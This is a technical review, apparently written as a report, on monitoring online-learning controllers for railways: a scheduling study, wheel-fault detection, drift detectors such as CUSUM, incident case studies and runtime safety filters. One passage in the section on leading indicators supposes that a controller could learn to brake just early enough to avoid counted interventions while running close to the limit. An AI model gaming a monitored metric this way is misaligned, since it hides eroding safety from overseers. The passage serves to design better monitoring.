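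Maze-Flatland has two policies. The dispatching policy decides only whether a waiting train should enter now or wait, based on how full the map is, how much time is left, and where the train's two shortest paths would clash with trains already running. Once the train has entered, the routing policy decides at each switch whether to keep it on its planned path, send it another way or stop it. Castagna and colleagues call the arrangement semi-hierarchical because the two policies work one after the other towards the same goal.

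Both policies learned offline. A planning program searched through many possible continuations of a simulated situation, and the policies learned to imitate its decisions. The researchers kept only decisions for trains that reached their destinations, so the policies had no examples from trains that got stuck. They froze the routing policy when more than half of 15 trains were arriving on a small map. The dispatching policy first imitated a simple rule that held back any train facing an immediate conflict, and then improved on runs with 10, 20 and 50 trains. In the final tests, each train used its own copy of both policies.

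The tests had five levels, from 7 trains to 80, with 50 random runs at each level. Breakdowns stopped a train for 20 to 50 time steps. Their probability fell from 1 in 540 at the lowest level to 1 in 7,200 at the highest. If these figures apply to each train at each step, a train broke down somewhere on the network about every 77 to 90 steps at every level. The upper levels were harder because the network was more crowded.

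Castagna and colleagues compared Maze-Flatland with four other methods: a greedy method that always takes the shortest route; the winner of the 2020 Flatland challenge, which involves no learning and plans trains one after another so that each avoids those already planned; a method that uses fixed rules to avoid deadlocks, in which trains block one another permanently; and TreeLSTM, an earlier reinforcement learning system. With 7 or 10 trains, all the methods except the greedy one performed about equally, and the 2020 winner brought the most trains to their destinations.

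Maze-Flatland performed comparatively better as traffic grew. With 80 trains, about half arrived, and on average no more than four ended in a deadlock. The other 36 or so had not set out or were still on their way when time ran out. According to the paper, Maze-Flatland nearly doubled the number of trains that arrived overall.

Further runs replaced one learned policy at a time with a greedy version. Learned routing with greedy dispatching worked as well as the full system with up to 10 trains, but in heavier traffic it jammed about as often as the greedy method. Much of the benefit on a crowded network therefore comes from learning when to release trains.

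The size of the improvement depends on the test conditions. Castagna and colleagues ran all trains at the same speed, whereas the 2020 winner and TreeLSTM were designed and tested for mixed speeds. At a single speed, about 64 of the 80 trains were active at once, compared with a peak of 46 at mixed speeds. Castagna and colleagues acknowledge that this made the older methods perform substantially worse, and they leave mixed speeds for future work. They also assume flawless communication between trains and do not address safety issues.

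Maze-Flatland is not close to replacing dispatchers, because running only half the trains would be a serious failure on a real railway. Delay was only a secondary goal, and average delay rose with traffic.

The results also qualify the argument about interlocking, because each move that leads to a deadlock can be safe on its own. A traffic controller that learned badly could therefore stop all traffic in an area without the interlocking refusing any route. Learning in service would also be harder than learning in Flatland, where the planning program could try many responses to the same breakdown, because dispatchers on a real line can try only one.

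### Advice on damaged wheels

Some railway models keep learning from a stream of data, but they give advice on maintenance and do not control anything. *Boosting-inspired online learning with transfer for railway maintenance* (Risca, Lourenço and Marreiros, 2025) presents BOLT-RM, which uses trackside sensors to detect flat spots on wheels and polygonal wear, in which a wheel loses its round shape.

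BOLT-RM receives its data in ten batches that simulate a year of traffic. For example, fast trains dominate the peak season, while the winter batch has slow trains with partly empty wagons. For each new batch, BOLT-RM trains a small neural network and replays stored examples from the earlier batches on which it performs worst. It then averages the outputs of the networks relevant to each kind of traffic. After all ten batches, its average accuracy was 93 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for a model trained only on the newest data.

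That comparison makes BOLT-RM look better than it should, because its rival had no means of remembering anything. The experiments on memory size are more informative. BOLT-RM reached 93 per cent with a limit of five batches in each round of training. Allowing all ten raised the figure to 95 per cent, but allowing eight lowered it to 83 per cent, because the model forgot one of the batches in the last round. Storing more old data therefore does not reliably prevent forgetting, and a railway could not assume that a larger memory is safer.

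Two of the later batches also gave poor results until the researchers adjusted the model's settings. Such adjustments are normal in research, where all the data are available from the start, but in service they would have to be made before there were any data from next winter's trains.

The other difficulty is that someone has to label the damaged wheels for the model. Lourenço and colleagues point out that many continual-learning methods need such labels, as well as information about when operating conditions have changed, and that a running railway cannot easily provide either. Their system first learns, without labels, what normal vibrations look like, and compresses each signal into 20 numbers. A small classifier then needs only a few labelled examples to recognise faults. On a fixed dataset, the classifier reached 95 per cent accuracy with the compressed signals and 72 per cent with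 hand-designed features.

Both studies used simulated trains, although BOLT-RM's track irregularities were based on measurements from Portugal's Northern Line. The studies are evidence that models can learn continually from railway-like data, but neither model has learned on a working railway.

Mistakes in this kind of work are easier to contain than mistakes in control. A maintenance engineer can inspect a wheel before acting on a warning, and an unnecessary warning only wastes time. A missed fault is more serious. If the workshop stops inspecting wheels that the model doesn't flag, the model's output in effect determines which trains may run.

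### Power grids and air traffic

AI4REALNET, a project funded by the European Union and Switzerland, studies AI for operating power grids, railways and air traffic. It also supported the work on Maze-Flatland. *Position paper on AI for the operation of critical energy and mobility* (Mussi, Losapio and colleagues, 2024) sets out the project's plan to train AI agents in simulators and have them work with people or under human supervision. The simulators are Grid2Op for power grids, Flatland for railways and BlueSky for air traffic.

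CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the project's report to the European Commission for the year to September 2025, describes three levels of control. People keep full control at the first level, people and AI learn together at the second, which the project calls co-learning, and AI takes full control at the third. Online learning is most explicit at the second level because the assistant is supposed to improve by working with its operators.

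*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes how an AI assistant would learn from a human operator. The assistant anticipates problems and recommends actions, then learns from the operator's feedback and actions. A separate function continuously monitors the assistant for anomalies, and a regulatory officer checks that decisions comply with the rules. The interface should also help operators learn, for example by showing them habits and biases in their own decisions.

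However, operators' reactions may be a poor guide to good decisions. A dispatcher with ten delayed trains may accept a suggestion because they have no time to think of a better one. If the assistant counts that as approval, it will make similar suggestions more often, which creates another feedback loop. Designers could reduce the problem by recording the outcome as well as whether the operator agreed.

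So far the project has defined 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios, and built programs that imitate cyberattacks and equipment failures in order to measure how well an AI system recovers from them. The CORDIS report also states that an agent trained by imitation outperformed others trained by deep reinforcement learning, but does not give the margin. The testing took place in simulated environments, some of it with people taking part, and none of the reported results comes from a controller that learned while running a live network.

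AI already assists grid operators. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe GridOptions as the first AI-based decision-support tool in the control room of a transmission system operator, a company that runs a high-voltage grid. It presents a range of options with evidence for and against each, and the operator decides. This is meant to stop people from accepting or rejecting a single recommendation too readily. GridOptions finds its options by optimisation, a search for good solutions to the current situation. A program can run such a search every day without changing its parameters, so a control room can use AI without anything there learning. Railway traffic management also relies mainly on conventional optimisation, according to the same paper.

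Air traffic management could use online learning in advance planning, and railways might do the same. Air traffic controllers have little time to question a recommendation about aircraft in flight, but planners begin balancing traffic and staffing up to seven days ahead. Leyli-abadi and colleagues note that this gives people ample time to review an automated system's recommendations. A system that proposed next week's plan could change every night as it learned, and someone could still check each plan before it affected an aircraft or a train.

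### Neural networks that adapted in flight

NASA went further with its Intelligent Flight Control System and let neural networks adapt while they helped to fly an NF-15B, a modified F-15 fighter with extra control surfaces, called canards, ahead of the wings. The system compared the aircraft's response with that of a reference model, which calculated how a healthy aircraft should behave. When the two differed, the networks adjusted their parameters and added a correction to the control commands.

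The engineers tested the system with simulated failures. In one test, software froze one of the stabilators, the movable surfaces of the horizontal tail. In another, it changed how the canards moved, abruptly making the aircraft less stable in pitch. The pilots flew both with and without the network's adaptation for direct comparison.

Several measures limited the harm a bad update could do. A limiter restricted the network's commands, and if they stayed out of range for too long, the aircraft returned to its conventional controls. The pilot could also disengage the experimental system at any time. Because the failure was simulated in software, disengaging also removed the failure and left the pilot with a healthy aircraft. Adams could not do this in the X-15 in 1967 because his electrical fault was real.

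The results were mixed. In the test with the frozen stabilator, which NASA's John Bosworth and Peggy Williams-Hayes reported in 2007, pilots had to hold formation with another aircraft. Adaptation generally improved the response in pitch, but in roll the aircraft showed a tendency towards pilot-induced oscillation, in which mistimed corrections by the pilot keep the aircraft swinging. In the test with the canards, which Bosworth reported in 2008, adaptation improved the stability margins and the aircraft followed its reference model more closely. However, the network's parameters kept changing as long as the pilot kept manoeuvring.

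Those flights are better evidence than any of the railway simulations because the network adapted to a real aircraft with a real pilot. They also show that a learning controller can improve one part of a task while making another worse. An average score over the whole flight might have hidden the problem in roll. However, these were trials in which test pilots flew planned manoeuvres and expected the failure, so they do not show how such a network would behave over years of ordinary service with nobody ready to switch it off.

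### What runs on railways today

The table places each system by whether it learned in service and where it ran.

| System | Learning | Where it ran |
|---|---|---|
| HOA, stopping at platforms | In service, according to a second-hand report | Reportedly daily subway operation |
| Energy management for freight trains | In service, limited to a few physical quantities | Daily operation |
| Q-learning for stopping at platforms | In simulation | Simulation |
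| Sophia University's driving controller | In simulation | Simulation |
| Maze-Flatland, rescheduling | Offline, then frozen | Simulation |
| BOLT-RM, wheel faults (advice only) | Continual, from simulated data | Simulation |
| AI4REALNET's agents | In simulators | Simulation |
| GridOptions, power grid (advice only) | Optimisation, with no learning in service reported | Control room |
| NASA's NF-15B | In service, within limits | Test flights |

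Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, the engineers at Alstom, likewise say that railways currently apply AI only to functions that are not safety-critical. Their examples of models mature enough for production include one that recognises trackside signals and one that finds wheel defects in photographs. They say the industry does not currently use AI to detect obstacles on the track, where a mistake could kill people. Their statement covers even frozen models, so railways are even less likely to trust a model that changes every day with a safety function.

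The statement is limited evidence because Alstom's engineers know their own company's products well but do not present a survey of the world's railways. They also mention a 1991 expert system for interlocking, in a discussion of regulated fields that use models people can fully understand. An expert system applies rules that people have written down, and many would call it AI. Railways may therefore be keeping learned models in particular out of safety functions, rather than all AI.

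HOA is also hard to classify. Its purpose, stopping at the exact place, is in Foreste and Viacava's lowest safety class, but it works by regulating braking effort, which they rated SIL 2.

Railways could therefore learn most from HOA. A log of its stops over several years, with the deceleration it selected each time and any ATP interventions, would be more useful than another comparison in simulation.

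## How can falling performance be detected in time?

A log of stops can help engineers judge a controller such as HOA years later. A program that analyses the same log as it grows is a performance monitor. Its alarm comes in time if someone can act before the decline becomes dangerous, and preferably before the controller learns further updates that make the cause harder to find.

### What a railway can measure, and how soon

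Some signs of falling performance appear within a second, and others only after an accident. The table lists them for a metro train that stops about every four minutes.

| Measurement | Available | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as speed, train weight and rail moisture | At once | Unfamiliar conditions do not always lead to worse control |
| Commands, and how often the safety filter blocks them | At once | An unusual command may be correct |
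| The controller's parameters | After each learned update | A large change may be harmless and a small one dangerous |
| Stopping error and braking distance | At each stop | A faulty position sensor can distort both |
| Delay and energy use | After a trip or a day | Weather, passengers and other trains also affect them |
| Dangerous overruns and collisions | Almost never | Too late, and too rare to count |

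A *leading indicator* is a measurement that tends to worsen before accidents become more frequent. Suppose 100 trains each make 300 stops a day, and ATP has to brake a train at one stop in a thousand. That gives about 30 interventions a day, usually plus or minus five or six. If a bad update doubled the rate, the next day's total would be around 60, far outside the normal variation. Dangerous overruns are so rare that a doubling of their rate would not be detectable in the records.

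In *Assured Autonomy* (2026), Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues propose indicators of this kind for autonomous systems that use generative AI. The indicators include near misses, the margin left before a safety limit, and how often a system reaches the same constraint. The paper is conceptual and does not test them on a working system.

A learning controller can also make an indicator less useful for predicting accidents. If the reward includes a penalty for each ATP intervention, the controller may learn to brake just early enough to avoid one. Interventions then fall to zero while trains routinely run close to the limit. The monitor should therefore record the remaining margin at every stop as well as the interventions.

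### Adding up small excesses

Stopping errors vary, so one bad stop proves little. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a standard detector that adds up small excesses until together they become convincing. After each stop *t* it takes the new error *x*ₜ and calculates

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *m* − *k*)

Here *m* is the normal average error and *k* is an allowance for ordinary variation. The detector raises an alarm when *S*ₜ exceeds a threshold *h*, then restarts from zero. The "max" stops the sum from going below zero. Without it, a year of good stops could push the sum far below zero, and the errors after a bad update would have to bring it all the way back up before the alarm went off.

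Suppose the average size of the stopping error, ignoring its direction, is 20 cm, with a standard deviation of 8 cm. To detect a rise of 8 cm in this average, the engineers set *k* to half of that rise, 4 cm, and *h* to 40 cm. In normal running, each stop lowers the sum by an average of 4 cm unless it is already near zero. After the rise, each stop adds an average of 4 cm, so the sum reaches 40 cm after about ten stops.

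For example, the errors after a bad update might be 30, 25, 36, 21, 33, 28, 31, 23 and 34 cm. Starting from zero, the sum goes to 6, 7, 19, 16, 25, 29, 36, 35 and 45 cm. The alarm goes off at the ninth stop, although none of the nine errors would stand out alone. A simpler detector that reacts only to single errors above 44 cm would take about 44 stops to detect the same rise and give slightly more false alarms.

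SAS, a maker of statistical software, publishes a table of average run lengths, the average number of measurements before an alarm. For these settings, the table gives 10.4 stops to detect the 8 cm rise and 931 stops between false alarms. Each train would therefore produce a false alarm only about every three days, but 100 trains would together produce about 32 a day.

Raising *h* reduces false alarms but delays real ones. The first three rows below come from the SAS table. The last row uses a standard approximation that matches those rows to within about 1 per cent.

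| Threshold *h* | False alarms, 100 trains | Stops to detect a rise of 8 cm | Rise of 4 cm | Rise of 2 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 cm | 89 a day | 8 | 27 | 77 |
| 40 cm | 32 a day | 10 | 38 | 142 |
| 48 cm | 12 a day | 12 | 51 | 251 |
| 96 cm | 1 in 35 days | 24 | 173 | 5,700 |

Raising the threshold from 40 to 96 cm nearly eliminates false alarms, and the detector still finds a large rise, such as 8 cm, in about an hour and a half. However, a rise of 2 cm would go unnoticed for 19 days instead of half a day. If the controller changes every night, many such rises could add up in that time.

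These figures assume that errors follow a bell curve and that each stop is independent of the last, but real stopping errors satisfy neither condition well. Their size cannot fall below zero but can occasionally be very large, and a wet rail affects many stops in a row. Both problems tend to increase false alarms, so a railway should test its settings on its own logs. Run lengths also vary widely. SigmaXL, another software maker, gives an example in which false alarms are 370 measurements apart on average, but half come within 255.

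A detector that ignores the direction of the error can also miss a shift towards longer overruns. If half the stops are 20 cm short of the mark and half are 20 cm past it, moving every stop forward by 5 cm produces errors of 15 and 25 cm, but the average size is still 20 cm. Because a small forward shift can greatly increase the risk of a dangerous overrun, the monitor needs a second CUSUM for errors past the mark.

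### What false alarms cost

If each alarm takes 15 minutes to check, 32 false alarms take up an eight-hour working day. Staff who rarely find a real fault will probably start to check less carefully.

The consequences can be fatal. On 22 June 2009, a Washington metro train struck the rear of a stopped train near Fort Totten station, killing nine people, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010).

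The metro located its trains with track circuits. Each circuit sends a signal along a section of rail, and a train's wheels short it out, so a missing signal means a train is present. METRO Magazine's *NTSB: Signal failure in D.C. crash* (2009) explains that at Fort Totten, a spurious signal from the circuit's own transmitter bypassed the rails and mimicked a valid one, so the circuit failed to detect the stopped train. The NTSB noted in its recommendation letter that the train-control system should have given the following train a speed that kept the two apart. Instead, the system directed that train forward at full speed.

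Tyson (2010) reported in the *Washington Post* that, before the crash, track-circuit problems set off thousands of alarms a week, which control-centre staff were not acknowledging. At 5,000 a week, an alarm would arrive about every two minutes. The investigators concluded that, with so many routine alarms, nobody could have expected the controllers to recognise the coming collision.

Two maintenance crews who worked at the site in the five days before the crash could also have found the fault. After a near-collision at Rosslyn in 2005, the metro had developed a test that would have shown the crews that the circuit was not detecting trains, but it had not put the test into general use. Archived data later showed that the Rosslyn circuit had been faulty since at least 1988.

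The Washington system did not learn, but a railway with a learning controller could make the same mistakes. The metro had the data it needed but no effective way to separate dangerous alarms from routine ones. A track circuit that wrongly reports a train only delays traffic, whereas one that fails to detect a train can cause a collision. Software can distinguish the two, because a real train cannot disappear from one section of track without entering the next. A learning controller can also make alarms harder to judge, because staff learn from experience which ones matter, and each update can make some of that experience obsolete.

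Dai and colleagues recommend setting thresholds by weighing missed detections, false alarms, delays and the workload of the people who review them. They also propose graded responses, from tightening the limits on what a system may do to requiring human approval. The stopping controller could grade its responses with two thresholds. At 40 cm, the software would pause learning on that train and keep the current parameters, which does almost no harm if the alarm is false. At 96 cm, it would call an engineer.

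A fleet that shares one version of the controller can combine its data. Averaging one stop from each of 100 trains reduces the standard deviation from 8 cm to 0.8 cm. With *k* and *h* reduced in proportion, CUSUM detects a rise of 2 cm after about three stops per train, or roughly 12 minutes, and gives one false alarm about every three days. When each train is monitored separately, CUSUM takes 142 stops to detect the same rise. If every train learns its own version, the railway loses this advantage.

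A detector that combines data from all the trains can raise a false alarm when it rains, because rain affects them all at once. It can also miss a fault on one train, because a rise of 8 cm on that train adds only 0.08 cm to the fleet average. The railway would therefore need the combined detector for shared updates and a separate one on each train for local faults.

### Windows that adjust their own length

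CUSUM requires engineers to choose *m* and *k* in advance. Adaptive-window detectors avoid this by comparing recent measurements with older ones. The best known, ADWIN, keeps a window of past measurements and splits it into an older and a newer part at many points. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance would plausibly explain, it raises an alarm and discards the older data. Otherwise the window keeps growing.

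The difference that chance can explain depends on the amount of data. With a standard deviation of 8 cm, the uncertainty in the difference between the averages of *n*₀ older and *n*₁ newer stops is

8 × √(1/*n*₀ + 1/*n*₁) cm

For 100 older and 25 newer stops, this is 1.8 cm. A detector that requires three times this value would react to a difference of about 5.4 cm. With 2,000 older and 500 newer stops, it would react to 1.2 cm. (ADWIN uses its own, more cautious formula, partly because testing many divisions creates more opportunities for false alarms.)

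The window therefore becomes more sensitive during long stable periods and adapts quickly after a sudden change. It is less suited to detecting a slow decline, because the older part of the window already contains some of the deterioration. After an alarm, the detector uses the new, worse level as its baseline, so someone has to act on that alarm rather than wait for another.

### Unfamiliar inputs and uncertain outputs

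Detectors based on stopping error need at least one bad stop, and usually several, before they can raise an alarm. Out-of-distribution detection can give an earlier warning by checking whether the inputs resemble the data engineers used to train or test the model. Range checks on each input help, but they miss unusual combinations. For example, a nearly empty train that responds slowly to the brakes may have a fault, but it would pass a range check because light loads are normal and so are slow responses on full trains.

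The most developed railway work on detecting falling performance comes from the safe.trAIn project, whose camera-based obstacle detectors learn before release and do not change afterwards. According to Zeller (2025), in *safe.trAIn*, the safety target is to miss no more than 1 per cent of obstacles, which the project considers as good overall as a human driver. Normal service cannot show whether the system achieves this, because regional trains rarely encounter obstacles and the 3/*n* rule requires about 300 in a row without a miss. The project therefore measures the miss rate offline, on data with known correct answers.

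Monitoring during operation is one of five parts of safe.trAIn's safety argument. Zeller says it has to be stricter than for conventional systems because AI's behaviour is more uncertain and its surroundings may change. *Finding Dino* (2024), by Sinhamahapatra, Schwaiger and colleagues, describes one of the project's monitors, PROWL, a method for finding unfamiliar objects in images.

PROWL starts with a list of objects that belong to the ODD. A general-purpose image model turns a few examples of each object into lists of numbers, called prototypes. In a new image, PROWL compares each pixel's numbers with the prototypes and marks the pixel as unknown if no prototype is similar enough. Engineers do not have to train PROWL on railway images, and 5 to 20 examples of each object can be enough.

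For the railway test, the list contained train cars, platforms, rails, fences, people and poles. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues found no public collection of railway images with unexpected objects, so they digitally painted objects into ordinary railway images. They measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a method finds most of the unknown pixels and wrongly marks few others. PROWL scored 14 alone and 90 when combined with CutLER, a program that outlines whole foreground objects.

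PROWL alone scored low because plants and buildings were not on the list, so it marked them as unknown. It also appears to rescale its scores within each image, which would give the least familiar part of even an ordinary scene the highest possible score for unfamiliarity. CutLER helped by removing background that was not part of an object.

The score of 90 probably overstates how well the combined method would work on a railway, because the method scored only 53 on photographs of small, real obstacles placed on roads. Trains take a long distance to stop, so small and distant objects are the ones they most need to detect early. Zeller shows PROWL correctly marking a shopping cart as unfamiliar, but also wrongly marking a signal box, ordinary railway equipment that was missing from the list. PROWL can also mark a person as unfamiliar if their pose hides important features.

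A better list would reduce such alarms. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe.trAIn* describes a standard way of classifying railway operating conditions that came out of the project and could help engineers write such a list. Even with a complete list, unfamiliarity is only indirect evidence of poor performance, because a controller may handle a new situation well or fail in a familiar one after a bad update.

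Comparing a model's uncertainty estimates with actual results can reveal falling performance. A model can predict a range instead of a single number, for example based on how much several trained networks disagree. If the stopping controller predicts a range for each stop that should contain the true stopping point 90 per cent of the time, about 30 of a day's 300 stops should fall outside it. If 60 do, the ranges are much too narrow or the conditions have changed.

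This check is useful because the train's true stopping point is known within minutes. An obstacle detector rarely gets such feedback. Networks that learned from the same data can also give the same wrong answer, just as copies of one program can fail together. In safe.trAIn, detectors were meant to estimate their uncertainty and pass it to the stage that combines their results, but Zeller reports that the project only partly implemented this.

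Online learning complicates out-of-distribution detection. If the controller trains on unfamiliar inputs and the detector adds them to its record of familiar data, the detector soon stops raising alarms about them, whether or not the controller has learned to handle the new conditions.

### When the baseline moves with the controller

CUSUM has the same problem. Recalculating *m* every night from the day's stops can hide a slow decline, although it seems reasonable because the old average error may no longer be a fair baseline after an online-learning controller changes.

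Suppose the average error grows by 0.25 cm a night. Each day's errors then average only 0.25 cm above the newly calculated baseline, far below the allowance of 4 cm. The fleet's false alarms rise from 32 to about 42 a day and stay there, which few people would notice. After four months, the average error has grown from 20 to 50 cm, and the train doors no longer line up properly with the platform doors.

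With *m* fixed at 20 cm, the average error would be 4 cm above the baseline after 16 days. Each train would then raise an alarm about every 38 stops, and the fleet would raise nearly 800 a day. Staff would be sure to notice the problem, but a control room should not have to handle so many alarms.

A fixed baseline can also delay detection. If learning reduces the average error to 15 cm, the controller can lose all of that improvement before a detector with the old baseline of 20 cm responds. One remedy is to let the software lower *m* automatically but require an engineer's approval to raise it. Another is to use two detectors, one with a recent baseline for sudden changes and one with a fixed baseline for slow ones.

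Neither remedy shows whether a decline comes from a bad update or from conditions such as fallen leaves, which may increase stopping errors under any controller. To find out whether learning is responsible, the railway can run a frozen copy of an earlier, accepted version in parallel. The copy receives the same inputs and calculates its own commands, but the train does not carry them out. If both versions still choose nearly the same braking distance, recent learning probably did not cause the decline.

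The frozen copy must control the train, not just calculate, to show where the train would have stopped. Suppose it controls one stop in ten, chosen at random. The fleet then makes 3,000 stops a day with the frozen copy and 27,000 with the learner. With one day's data, the uncertainty in the difference between their average errors is about 0.15 cm, so a difference of half a centimetre would show up within a day. For a single train, the uncertainty is ten times as large, so it would take months to find a difference that small.

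The comparison also helps identify the cause. If both versions get worse, the conditions have probably changed. If only the learner gets worse, its updates are the likely cause. If only the frozen copy gets worse, the learner may be compensating for worn brakes, which hides the wear.

The random choice matters. If drivers or software switch to the frozen copy only in difficult conditions, it will look worse than it is. The frozen copy will also become outdated eventually, so the railway needs a rule for replacing it. (Testing a candidate update against the current version before release is a separate use of the same comparison.)

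### Faults in the data and software around the learner

Even a well-chosen detector can fail if it receives the wrong data, or if the train is running a different software version from the one on record. Some of the clearest evidence about such faults comes from clinical trials of health apps whose algorithms learned from users during the trial.

Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues (2025) warn in *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* that errors can spread quickly and silently in the feedback loop of an algorithm that learns online. They draw on three apps. HeartSteps encourages physical activity, Oralytics encourages toothbrushing, and MiWaves helps young adults reduce their cannabis use. In each, an algorithm decides whether to send a message, observes what the user does, and updates its parameters.

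They recommend monitoring whether the algorithm makes each decision at the right time, with the right inputs and according to the released program. The system should also record:

- every input, decision and outcome, with the time on the user's own device
- the parameters before and after each update, and any random numbers the algorithm used
- the version of the program, separately from the learned parameters
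- errors, missing data and any values that the software filled in.

The last item comes from a mistake in HeartSteps. When recent step counts arrived late, the software substituted estimates so that the algorithm could still make a decision. It kept no record of these estimates once the real counts overwrote them, so the researchers could not reconstruct why the algorithm had made some of its decisions. A train that estimates its speed during a sensor failure would need to keep that estimate even after the correct value became available.

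A complete record also lets engineers repeat an update. In Oralytics and MiWaves, researchers recalculated the parameters from the stored data after each update, and the results matched those in the live system throughout both trials. On a railway, this check would reveal whether a train had used corrupted data or failed to install an update. It would not show whether the update was good, because a bad update can also be repeated with the same result.

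*Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) reports findings from monitoring two digital interventions, Oralytics and MiWaves. Oralytics had 79 participants for 70 days each and updated its algorithm weekly. MiWaves had 122 participants for 30 days and updated daily. The teams graded problems by urgency. Red marked possible harm to participants or to the scientific value of the data, yellow marked problems that kept the algorithm from learning or personalising properly, and green marked problems to document for later analysis.

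Both trials checked whether the algorithm sent too many or too few messages and whether its probabilities stayed within set limits. These most obvious safety checks never found a problem, but other faults occurred. A shared computer ran out of memory, a database lost its connection, and a server dropped requests when it received too many. In MiWaves, the team removed some fraudulent participants on the first day without updating the algorithm, which then assigned some people messages meant for others.

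A railway could make a similar mistake if, when replacing a train, it loaded the learned brake settings onto the wrong vehicle. Each setting would be within its limits, so the settings would pass a range check. The monitor would also have to check that the settings, sensor data and train number all belonged to the same train.

These trials were small, their algorithms were fairly simple, and an unwanted message is far less serious than a late brake command. The results also cover only faults that someone noticed. Staff discovered one of them when they saw that only a few Oralytics users had any messages scheduled. The algorithm was working correctly, but another program had not waited long enough for its results and had sent out blank schedules.

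A similar fault on a Welsh railway put people at risk but caused no accident. The Cambrian Coast line uses a European signalling system that sends speed limits directly to the driver's display. On the morning of 20 October 2017, four trains travelled without data on temporary speed restrictions. One approached a level crossing at 80 km/h instead of the required 30, according to *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB). A person who first saw that train 200 metres away would have had 9 seconds to get clear instead of 24.

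The signalling computer on the Cambrian line had restarted automatically the evening before and failed to upload the speed restrictions. A display screen wrongly showed them as loaded and ready to send to the trains, according to Network Rail's summary of the investigation, and Modern Railways reported that the signallers had no sign that anything was wrong. RAIB's *Loss of speed restrictions on the Cambrian line* (2018) reports that the fault was discovered when a driver told a signaller that the speed on the cab display did not reflect the restrictions.

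A learning controller would depend on the same kind of data transfer as the system on the Cambrian line, which did not learn, but would use it far more often. A screen in the control centre might show that a train had returned to an accepted version while the train was still using a bad update. To prevent this, the train can calculate a short code from the parameters it is using and send it back to be compared with the code for the approved version.

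If a train receives no speed restrictions, the line may have none or the upload may have failed. The signalling system can remove this ambiguity by sending a message that confirms the list of restrictions is complete, even when it is empty. The train can then treat the absence of that message as a fault.

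## How can unsafe commands be blocked before they take effect?

A performance monitor usually raises an alarm only after several bad stops, but one bad command can cause an accident. A safety filter checks each command before it reaches the brakes or points. A correct filter gives the same protection whatever the controller has learned, so engineers can verify one fixed program instead of re-verifying the controller after every update.

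A filter on the learner's commands only helps if it is far simpler than the learner. In *Certified Control*, Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) call the parts of a system on which its safety depends the *trusted base*. Anything else can fail without making the system unsafe. The trusted base should be small because proving software correct is slow. The paper's example is seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines, whose proof ran to about 200,000 lines and took 25 to 30 person-years. Jackson and colleagues doubt that such a proof is feasible, with any amount of effort, for the machine learning in autonomous cars.

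ATP already works this way, leaving ATO in control until the train reaches a limit. But it enforces only speed and stopping limits, and does so by braking hard. A filter built for a learning controller could guard against other hazards, such as overheating the brakes on a long descent, and could correct a command gently before ATP has to act.

### Switching to a verified controller

The *Simplex architecture* has two controllers. An advanced controller, which may be a learner, normally runs the system. A decision module switches to a simpler, verified controller before the system reaches a state where that controller could no longer keep it safe.

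Timing that switch is the difficult part. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as admissible if it satisfies all the safety limits, and as recoverable if the verified controller can keep the system safe from there on. A train travelling at 40 metres per second (144 km/h) with 500 metres of movement authority left is in an admissible state because it has not yet broken any limit, but the state is not recoverable because the train can no longer stop in time.

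Suppose the verified controller does nothing except brake to a stop. The brakes take 3 seconds to act, and engineers guarantee a deceleration of at least 0.7 metres per second squared. From 40 metres per second, stopping takes

40 × 3 + 40²/(2 × 0.7) = 120 + 1,143 = 1,263 metres

The decision module has to switch before the remaining distance falls to 1,263 metres. If it checks the train every half second, the train covers another 20 metres before the next check. If the learner is accelerating at 0.5 metres per second squared, the stopping distance also grows by 15 metres in that time. The module therefore has to switch when about 1,298 metres remain.

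The guarantee holds if the verified controller can stop the train from every state that engineers have marked as recoverable, the decision module calculates the boundary correctly, and its measurements are right. The learner must also be unable to delay the switch, for example by using up the computer's processing time. In the usual design, engineers certify the decision module and the verified controller beforehand, as *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes.

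The verified controller does not have to match the learner's abilities, which *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats as fundamental to Simplex. In Auto GCAS, a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground, the verified controller only rolls the aircraft and pulls up (*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021). Jackson and colleagues describe a more capable one in the Boeing 777, where the main controller works alongside a second controller based on the control laws of the older 747.

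Some later designs relax these requirements. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replace the advance proof of the backup controller with checks during operation, so the program that checks the controller's commands must be proved correct instead. They prove that their architecture is safe. In a case study, neural networks kept groups of simulated F-16s from colliding, although the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

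In traditional Simplex, the backup controller stays in charge permanently after a switch. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) instead retrains the neural controller online after an unsafe command and later returns control to it. On a railway, this would be risky because it means trusting a learned update made just after the controller had failed.

### Shields built from formal rules

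Simplex suits a train that can always fall back on braking. But a traffic controller chooses among separate actions, such as setting a route or holding a train, and its rules may cover a whole sequence of events. For such cases, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) showed in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* how to generate a filter, which they call a *shield*, automatically from written rules.

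Engineers first write the rules in temporal logic, a notation with operators such as "always" and "at the next step". They also write a coarse model of the surroundings that includes everything that might happen after each action. A program then combines the two into a game in which the surroundings always make the worst possible move, and finds the states from which the controller can keep to the rules forever. In service, the shield blocks any action that might lead outside these states and permits the rest.

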